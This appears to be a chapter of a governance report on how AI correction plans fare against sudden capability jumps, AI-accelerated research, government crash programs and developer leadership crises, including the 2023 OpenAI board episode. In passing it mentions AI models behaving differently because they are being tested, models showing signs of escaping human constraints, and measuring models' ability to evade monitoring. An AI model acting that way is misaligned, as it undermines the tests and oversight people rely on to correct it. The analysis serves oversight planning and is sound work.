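Some methods help more as models grow, so a small trial can underestimate a new method's efficiency in a large run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to match the transformer at a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much at a higher level. Later refinements to the transformer gave about the same gain at every size tested.

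Suppose a small trial suggests that a new method is 1.5 times as efficient. The developer doubles its computation and expects a threefold step, which is below the checkpoint. If the method turns out to be five times as efficient at full size, the developer has taken the tenfold step without knowing it.

Algorithmic advances also seem to have helped the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 30.8 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek's most useful innovations work best at scale.

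Other gains have been more gradual. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each combination of public training methods and datasets from different years. From 2019 to 2025, better data made pretraining 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain was 44-fold, or slightly less than a doubling each year. Much of the gain from data came from collecting more of the web and filtering it better, work that adds up steadily. But their largest training runs were tiny by the standards of leading developers, so they would have missed much of the benefit of any method that works best at scale.

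Ho and colleagues looked at the results instead of the methods. They took 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted a formula that gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent, and α controls how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The most capable models improved almost linearly, by about 0.55 units a year, which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This is good evidence that overall progress has been fairly smooth. However, a single number per model can hide a jump in one skill, and that skill may be a dangerous one.

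That may be what happened in April 2026, when Britain's AI Security Institute saw large jumps in hacking ability from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview also stood out on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general capability index. According to Anthropic figures quoted in a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post about the model, Anthropic's best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, so it arrived about five months early. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above the trend, which shows that a developer's next release can look ordinary even after a large jump.

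In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, said that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A regulator that examined only larger training runs would have missed these models. McCandlish said that Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10^25, which would probably cover more of its own models.

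### Whether reasoning models were a jump or a trend

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering, are the best recent example of a new method. OpenAI released a preview of the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports figures from Kaplan's article that compare o1 with GPT-4o. The two models had almost the same pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, the measure OpenAI's chief scientist proposed as a basis for shared limits. But GPT-4o scored 127 on AECI and o1 scored 142.5, an improvement that pretraining loss alone didn't show.

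Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* includes enough scores to see what happened to the frontier as a whole.

| Period | Change in the best score | Points per month |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to May 2024 | 125.8 (GPT-4) to 132.3 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.5 |
| May to December 2024 | 132.3 to 142.3 (o1) | 1.5 |
| December 2024 to August 2025 | 142.3 to 150.0 (GPT-5) | 1.0 |

Progress was fastest while reasoning models were arriving, and afterwards it stayed about twice as fast as before, so they brought both a jump and a steeper trend. The individual scores are uncertain by several points, but a more careful analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), came to the same conclusion. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each kind predicted later models. On three of the measures, the best fit was two straight lines, with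 the one for reasoning models starting higher and rising two to three times as fast.

Some smoothly accelerating curves fit the data almost as well, so the change may have been gradual. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Models had only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and developers hadn't focused on training them for such conditions. The other three measures lean heavily towards mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well.

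The industry average also hides differences between companies. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's didn't speed up until late 2025. A correction plan has to work for a single company, whose progress can change abruptly while the industry's changes much less.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

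Reasoning models built on language models, but some researchers expect a bigger break. Steven Byrnes argued in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that a new kind of AI will arrive suddenly and need surprisingly little computing power. Language models learn mostly by imitating what people have written, which makes them useful early and lets them improve gradually. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to learn more like a brain. It would look unimpressive for a long time, but once it could do anything remarkable, very little further research would take it far beyond human ability. He cites the human brain as his main reason to think such a system wouldn't need a huge data centre.

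Christiano and others expect AI progress to be continuous. They argue that before anyone builds an extremely capable system, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one, because many people have strong reasons to look for each improvement. Continuous progress can still be very fast. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Even the four-year doubling would be far faster than today's growth.

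Byrnes also expects language models to improve smoothly, so their smooth record supports Christiano less than it seems to. Byrnes predicts a sudden jump from a different method, so the most useful evidence will come from early versions of new methods. If Christiano is right, a new method should be clumsy but useful for a few things for a year or more, and attract investment as it improves. If Byrnes is right, it should do almost nothing useful and then overtake language models within months.

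Knowing how much computing power new methods need would also help settle the question. The transformer and DeepSeek's innovations both helped most at large scale, which suggests that the companies with the biggest data centres will usually benefit first. A small group matching the leading models with a few hundred chips would be strong evidence for Byrnes's view.

The historical evidence partly supports each side. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, replacing LSTMs with transformers made a huge difference, and developers made a mistake in how they scaled up their models that they didn't correct until 2022. Both changes were abrupt for the people who made them, but neither took language models from useless to superhuman.

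The clearest evidence that Byrnes is right would be the jump itself, which would come too late for a correction plan to use. Someone who thinks he is probably wrong should still test the plan against his scenario. It is the hardest case for staged scaling, because there would be no useful weaker version of the system to practise on.

### AI systems that do AI research

AI could also speed up progress without a new kind of learning, by doing more of the research itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put recent growth at about threefold a year for algorithmic efficiency and fivefold for training computation, or fifteenfold for effective compute. A developer that tests a new model every three months then takes a step of

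15^(3/12) ≈ 2

between tests. If progress doubles in speed, the same three months bring

15^(6/12) ≈ 3.9

which is almost the whole fourfold step. The developer hasn't changed its schedule, but each round of tests has to cover twice as many months of ordinary progress.

Anthropic's firmest promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, and its threshold for these models covers such breakthroughs. It includes models that could replace the company's researchers, as well as "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial part of the reason. It compares the pace of progress with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models.

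If progress doubles in speed, two years of ordinary progress happen in one. Suppose an ordinary year brings a threefold increase in computation and a threefold increase in efficiency, so that effective compute grows ninefold. Because this growth multiplies, at double the speed effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, rather than 18-fold.

Anthropic may already be close to this threshold. METR spent eleven weeks inside the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about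 80 percent of the current acceleration.

An estimated speedup of 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether a company has passed a factor of 2. In August, the public version of an Anthropic report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

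Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argued that nobody has a measure of AI capability on which every point represents the same amount of improvement. Without such a measure, it is hard to say what "twice as fast" means, although developers can still tell that a model does things its predecessor couldn't.

People also disagree about the cause. nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic's acceleration might simply be the benefit of reasoning training, which OpenAI got a year earlier. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more computing power for experiments. He used a formula in which progress is proportional to

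labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes about 1.46 times as fast. It becomes twice as fast only if the company also doubles its research compute. Allowing for this, Tadepalli estimated that AI accounted for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

The cause of faster progress doesn't change the size of the step between tests, but it does affect whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. A dispute over the cause could therefore delay a decision while the models keep improving. A tester should check whether the plan requires more frequent tests as soon as progress speeds up, or only after the company agrees on the cause.

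Much greater acceleration is possible. In its 2025 study, METR asked eight experts and ten people with strong forecasting records how likely a threefold acceleration in effective compute was before 2029. The experts' median estimate was 20 percent, and the forecasters' was 8 percent. The study was a small pilot, conducted before most of the acceleration at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's 2026 assessment found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

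### How fast an insight spreads

A developer can also lose its lead if others learn how its breakthrough works. Model weights are enormous files, but an important idea can be short enough to explain in a conversation. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that the central idea of the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The RAND team found 44 ways algorithmic insights could leak, and the experts considered human weaknesses a serious risk even when attackers are unsophisticated.

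Outsiders can guess at some methods from the way a product behaves, even if nothing leaks. RAND gives the concept of reasoning models as an example of an insight that is easy to notice. Other insights leave no visible trace. The advantage from an insight may last weeks or years, depending on how soon someone else discovers it or finds something better.

Like stolen code, a stolen method is useful only to someone who can afford to train a model, but it can improve every model they build from then on. It is therefore worth most to a rival developer or a state, and a criminal group would probably have to sell it.

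Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 100 units of effective compute, and a rival can afford only 25. If the rival learns a method that is five times as efficient, it reaches

25 × 5 = 125

without buying a single chip. The original developer may still be well ahead, since it has the same method and more chips. But a plan that relied on the rival's shortage of chips to keep it below the danger level has failed.

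Developers can slow the spread of algorithmic insights by telling each employee only what they need to know. RAND considers this the central principle for protecting them, but the strictest versions involve isolated buildings and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to see a jump coming. Anthropic kept most of the evidence that METR found most informative out of the published assessment, because it could help other developers move faster. This may have protected Anthropic's lead, but it means the public has to trust METR's judgement about how fast the company is moving.

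### Checks that survive a jump

A check still works after a breakthrough if it depends on what the model can do rather than on the resources used to develop it. The table compares three possible triggers for retesting when a developer either doubles its computation and adopts a more efficient method or gives an existing model much more reinforcement learning.

| Trigger | Pretraining becomes five times as efficient | Much more reinforcement learning |
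|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | Misses it, because the run is only twice as large | Counts the extra operations, but not what they achieve |
| Pretraining loss | Catches it | Misses it |
| Results on capability tests | Catches it | Catches it, unless the tests are too easy |

According to oaoage's account of Kaplan's article, limits based on pretraining loss have two further problems. Developers can change the measured loss by changing how they train or evaluate a model, and a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Kaplan wants developers to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

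If the developer waits until training ends to test its model, the model may already be too capable for its safeguards. The developer can instead save copies during training and run quick automatic tests on each one. Suppose it plans a 50-day run and has forecast how well the finished model will do. If the new method is five times as efficient, a saved copy should reach the forecast level on about day 10. The developer can then pause training with a model no more capable than the one it had prepared for, and run its full tests before continuing.

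The forecast has to come from trials at several sizes, because one small trial can miss a gain that grows with scale. The developer also has to keep testing during reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable even if pretraining went as expected. Someone also has to be willing to interrupt an expensive run when its results are better than planned.

Some checks don't depend on any particular training run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. A sharp rise in the share of research done by AI would be a reason to start testing more often before the next model exists. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check its figures.

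Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Easy tests don't distinguish well between strong models, so a developer should keep some tests that its current models almost always fail and treat sudden success on them as a reason to stop.

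## International crises and crash programs

An international crisis can ruin a correction plan even if neither the model nor the developer's lead over its rivals has changed. If a government believes that a hostile state is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, it may start a crash program. The developer's staff would still have the same tests, but someone else would decide how long the tests could take.

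### What changes when a government is in a hurry

The table matches the main changes to the five conditions that correction plans assume.

| Change | Conditions it damages | Conditions it may improve |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter tests | Predictable steps: work on the next model starts before anyone understands the last one. A lead over rivals: officials use any lead to go faster | None |
| Secrecy | Working levers outside the developer: courts and regulators can't act on what they don't know about | Exclusive control of the weights: fewer people can reach them |
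| Officials take over decisions | Someone with the power to halt: the people who best understand the model's faults may be unable to stop it | Someone with the power to halt: a government can stop all its country's developers at once |
| Military and intelligence use | Exclusive control of the weights, and someone with the power to halt: the developer can't reach copies on classified networks, and their users come to depend on them | None |

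Officials also become the model's legitimate overseers. A corrigible model would stop if they told it to, but it would also carry on if they ignored a warning.

Secrecy and haste make each other worse. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. A program that allows two weeks for testing has no time for a similar assessment, even if all the assessors have security clearances.

### The Manhattan Project

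The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the best historical test of how checks fare in a crash program. It grew out of a fear that Germany would build a bomb first. General Leslie Groves, who ran it from September 1942, built huge factories before anyone had shown that their processes would work. The project cost about $2 billion.

The Manhattan Project's scientists tested a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. They never tested the uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima three weeks later, because they trusted its simpler design and had no uranium to spare.

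Secrecy endangered the Manhattan Project's workers. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, recalled in *Los Alamos from Below* that most staff at the Oak Ridge uranium plant didn't know what their product was for. A visiting physicist found them handling the uranium in ways that could have started a nuclear reaction. The few who knew how much uranium a bomb needed didn't know that a much smaller amount is dangerous in water, which slows neutrons. The army let Feynman explain this only after he said Los Alamos couldn't otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety.

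The most serious safety question, which Edward Teller raised in the summer of 1942, was whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if the explosion made nitrogen nuclei fuse, the energy they released might heat the surrounding air enough to make it fuse too, and so on around the world. Hans Bethe soon concluded that it wouldn't. The physicists compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast hot air loses energy as radiation. They found that the air would always lose energy faster than fusion supplied it, so the reaction would die out.

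Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* in August 1946, a year after Hiroshima. Even then they recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

Despite their hurry, Manhattan Project scientists checked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and they correctly concluded that it would not. That is encouraging, but secrecy meant that only people connected with the project could check the calculation, and bomb designers later made large mistakes. In 1954, they expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release as much energy as about 6 million tons of TNT. It released the equivalent of 15 million tons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese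 fishing boat. The designers could learn from that mistake, but nobody would have survived to learn from a mistake about the atmosphere.

The project also continued after the fear that started it had gone. In November 1944, an American intelligence team in Strasbourg found the papers of a leading German physicist. Samuel Goudsmit, the team's chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and wasn't close to one. The Americans carried on and tested their first bomb almost eight months later. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos on grounds of conscience.

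Inertia is only part of the explanation. Groves wanted firmer evidence about Germany, the war with Japan continued, and officials had discussed Japanese targets as early as 1943. Still, a government's promise to slow down if its rival turns out to be far behind means little unless someone is assigned to check and has the authority to act on what they find.

State control did give the president clear power to call a halt. The air force had orders to drop more atomic bombs as they became ready. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Harry Truman ordered that no more be dropped without his express permission.

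The Manhattan Project was less successful at security. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945 and didn't confess until January 1950. The Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. On that estimate, espionage cut the American lead from about six or seven years to four. Espionage might have cut the lead further if the Soviet Union hadn't also had to find uranium and build reactors.

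The United States had little idea how close the Soviet Union was to building an atomic bomb. In July 1949, weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most probable date.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Klaus Fuchs could describe the American atomic bomb to the Soviet Union, but the Soviets still had to build one. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only the chips to run it. A single spy could therefore reduce an AI program's lead much more than Fuchs reduced America's lead in nuclear weapons.

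The Manhattan Project physicists could calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Nobody has a theory for calculating whether a much more capable AI model would cause a catastrophe, so developers have to rely on tests, and a crash program cuts testing. Some AI models, unlike bombs, also behave differently because they are being tested.

A bomb project has an obvious finish, too. An AI program could always build a better model, so "emergency" conditions might last for years.

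AI developers have an advantage over bomb designers because they can build and study weaker models before stronger ones, whereas a bomb either explodes or it doesn't. A crash program could keep that advantage if officials allowed time to learn from each model.

### What governments had done by December 2026

No government had announced a crash program to build superintelligence by early December 2026. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. So far, the US government has instead pressured private developers, sometimes in secret.

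On 4 October, President Donald Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026), it will coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead on AI and report to Trump and his chief of staff. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. It is a task force rather than a program to build AI, but if the White House started such a program, it would already have a group to run it.

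The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is about who decides how the military uses a model. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) describes how it began. Claude was the first frontier model on classified government networks, but early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded permission to use it for "all lawful use cases". Anthropic refused because of concerns about mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that attack without human intervention. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. This label, usually reserved for foreign adversaries, effectively bars defence contractors from doing business with Anthropic.

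Anthropic sued in two courts, and they disagreed. In August, a federal judge in California called the supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a case about a different rule. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the full court probably will, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases.

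The appeals court's reasoning is a problem for reversible deployment because the military may see a developer's ability to change a deployed model as a threat, even though the same ability lets the developer repair it. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block national-security work. The feared manipulation had not happened, and *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports that a California judge saw no "articulable basis" for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

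Axios reported in April that Anthropic had told the appeals court it has no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon has deployed and no way to see what they are doing. If Anthropic finds a dangerous fault in Claude, it can warn the Pentagon but can't withdraw the deployed copies.

The Pentagon can remove AI models itself, but not quickly. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, swapping one model for another takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer, and the Pentagon planned to phase Claude out over six months. Defense One (2026) reported that the military would also have to check that the replacements worked as expected. The Pentagon was reportedly still asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's tools. It would need that information before it could withdraw a faulty model everywhere.

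In another case, the government slowed AI research. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal it.

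VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story from 7 December, cites unnamed sources who say all three did. They say Anthropic's work has been on hold since October and Google's slowed almost to a stop in November. If the sources are right, the NSA got three competitors to stop the same kind of work, which no company's own safety policy can do. Anthropic apparently paused before Google, so the companies didn't all stop at once.

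Reuters' sources say the NSA is considering going further, with security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptography research with AI and a requirement that the agency see significant findings first. Reuters couldn't determine whether these proposals would become formal rules. The government tried to restrict many encryption programs in the 1990s and failed.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. This could be a valuable check on developers, but VandeHei doesn't identify the models or the reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether the decisions were good. The NSA also breaks codes, so it may want to use some of the capabilities it is supposed to restrain.

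Concern about losing control of AI has grown in official Chinese writing. In November 2026, the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay is some evidence against the assumption, often used to justify an American race, that Chinese leaders would ignore the danger. But it isn't a policy, and China could worry about losing control and still race.

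### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of sabotage can deter a state from racing for AI dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction.

A state that sees its rival starting such a dash has a strong reason to stop it, whether or not it expects the dash to work. The rival could dominate everyone else if it succeeds, and if it loses control of its AI, the disaster could spread across borders. The state could begin with spying and covert tampering, move on to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and bomb them as a last resort. A government that expects this response has much less to gain from a dash.

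The threat can work even if sabotage is far from certain. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that holding back is worth 10 to a government, an undisturbed dash is worth 25 on average, and a sabotaged one is worth −20. If the chance of sabotage is s, a dash is worth the same as holding back when

25(1 − s) − 20s = 10

which gives s = 1/3. Any higher chance of sabotage makes the dash a bad bet.

But a rival has to notice the dash, decide to act and succeed. If the chances of these are 50, 80 and 50 percent, the chance of sabotage is

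0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2

and the dash is worth 16, so the government goes ahead. Raising the chance of noticing to 90 percent raises the chance of sabotage to 0.36 and lowers the value of the dash to 8.8, so the government holds back.

A crash program is difficult to notice because it may look like ordinary commercial AI work. A rival can photograph a data centre from space, but the images won't show what is running inside or whether researchers have found a much more efficient method. States also have to agree, at least roughly, on how much progress is too much, and even developers struggle to tell when AI is doubling the speed of their research.

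The Second World War also shows that a state can sabotage a rival that isn't close to success. Germany wasn't close to a bomb, but the Allies attacked the Vemork plant in Norway, which made heavy water for German nuclear research. Norwegian commandos destroyed equipment there in February 1943. The plant was working again within months, so American bombers attacked it that November. Saboteurs then sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water in February 1944. The attacks killed Norwegian civilians.

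An AI program might recover from an attack faster if it kept copies of its weights in several places. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war, so the government there might not believe a threat to do so. If it did, it might hide its data centres or rush to finish its AI program before anyone could attack. Sabotage could also damage the systems that monitor a model, or introduce faults that its developer's tests aren't designed to find.

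The threat of sabotage is more likely to deter a large, visible project than a secret one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also recommend greater transparency and inspections, which make it easier to notice a crash program and don't require anyone to attack a data centre. These measures could also reassure a government that its rival isn't racing, which the threat of sabotage can't do.

### What still works under state control

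A state can protect model weights from outside attackers better than a company can, and RAND thought developers would probably need government help to reach SL5, its highest security level. But Klaus Fuchs spied for the Soviet Union from inside the Manhattan Project, so planners shouldn't assume that a government program would keep out every spy.

A state can also order several developers to halt, but it is less clear whether officials would use that power in a crisis. Truman restricted atomic bombing when Japan was close to surrender, and the NSA has its own reasons to care about encryption. Neither case shows that a government would stop a project it thought it needed to avoid defeat.

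Outside scrutiny weakens the most. Courts examined the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in public, but the rulings in August and September came about six and seven months after the designation, too late to prevent any harm that becomes irreversible within weeks. Anthropic also knew what the government had done and could sue over it, but a developer under secret orders might not be able to tell anyone that officials had ignored a failed test.

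Some independent review can survive inside the government. At Oak Ridge, the army backed down because a separate laboratory could refuse to accept responsibility for safety. An AI program could give a separate agency access to its test results and the authority to block deployment. If the reviewers answer to the person running the program, a tester should score outside scrutiny as lost, even if the program protects the model weights well.

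## Governance crises inside AI developers

If a developer's leaders disagree about who is in charge, an order to halt a model may achieve nothing, even if the weights are secure. Whoever gives the order needs authority and accurate reports about the model. The company also needs skilled staff who are willing to carry out the order, and it must be able to afford the delay.

A leadership crisis can remove all four correction options, because they all depend on people in and around the company trusting one another. If a board fires the chief executive and half the managers expect the old one back within a week, those managers may ignore the replacement's orders and stop passing bad news to the board. The engineers who know how to shut down the model may be talking to other employers, and investors may hold back money until the dispute ends.

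### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the nonprofit owned a company that controlled the for-profit business, and Microsoft had only a minority economic interest in that business. The independent directors held no shares, so they had no financial reason to put growth ahead of safety.

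Some of OpenAI's directors had stopped trusting what Sam Altman, the chief executive, told them. Their reasons became clearer in 2026, when many of the people involved testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had been worried for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Helen Toner, another director, learned about the launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, as Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the release of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's internal safety board had evaluated it was another warning sign for the directors.

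The crisis unfolded over a few days in November 2023:

- On Friday the 17th, OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had removed Altman because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Greg Brockman lost his post as chairman and quit the company.
- On Sunday, the board replaced Murati, who was trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employees who wanted to join them.
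- By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They demanded that the directors reinstate Altman and resign. Sutskever signed too, and investors were considering legal action.
- On Tuesday, the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had both voted to remove him, left the board. Microsoft later gained a non-voting observer.

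### A legal right and a usable one

The law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of the new board hired to investigate, found that the old board had acted within its discretion when it fired Altman. But the old board couldn't enforce the decision because 97 percent of the staff were threatening to leave.

Microsoft's offer made the threat believable. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the company finished the legal work for a new subsidiary within 24 hours, The American Bazaar reports. Microsoft estimated that hiring Altman and his colleagues could cost nearly $25 billion, about $32 million for each of OpenAI's 770 employees. Microsoft was one of the few companies that could pay that, and it already supplied OpenAI's computers. Nadella also testified that he had wanted to be sure of access to the intellectual property OpenAI was producing, according to GeekWire. Law360's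 *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* reports that he denied demanding Altman's return, though the job offers made such a demand almost unnecessary.

If the board had instead been trying to halt a dangerous model, the same staff could have moved to Microsoft, where the board had no authority, and built something similar. The staff letter, quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, complained that the directors had said allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That is a reasonable position for a charity that exists to protect the public, but only if destroying the company also stops the work.

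It is also unclear who could have handled an emergency that Monday. Shear had the authority, but he had held the job for a day, and according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* he threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence against Altman. Engineers might still have obeyed his order to shut down an obviously dangerous model. A more ambiguous warning, the kind managers debate for a week, would probably have had to wait. A tester should therefore score the power to halt as delayed during the crisis, and as lost for any harm that becomes irreversible within days.

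### A failed safeguard or a corrected mistake

Some people see the crisis as the failure of a safety mechanism. The nonprofit's founders designed its board to resist investors, but it gave in within five days. McCauley testified that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati, who helped bring Altman back, testified that he told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). The letter didn't prove that the staff trusted him. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed because she feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Employees also had money at stake, since the company was about to let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

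Others think the staff corrected a bad decision. WilmerHale found that the board had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The board hadn't warned important partners or foreseen that its actions would destabilise the company. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and the decision didn't arise from concerns about product safety. PYMNTS reported at the time that the staff had complained in their letter that the directors had given no evidence. Altman told the jury much the same, according to Quartz (2026), and called the firing an "incredible betrayal".

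WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents, so its criticism of the board's methods deserves weight. But OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and trust and safety are hard to separate. Part-time directors learn about a model's dangers mainly from managers, so they can't judge whether a model is safe if they can't believe the chief executive.

Both interpretations can be true, but they suggest different fixes. If the board failed because staff and a rich partner could overrule it, a correction plan needs a halt that outsiders can enforce. If it failed because it gave no reasons, the plan needs evidence collected in advance and halting rules that staff have already accepted. It's impossible to tell from one case which fix would have been enough, so a careful plan includes both.

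### Safety teams after the crisis

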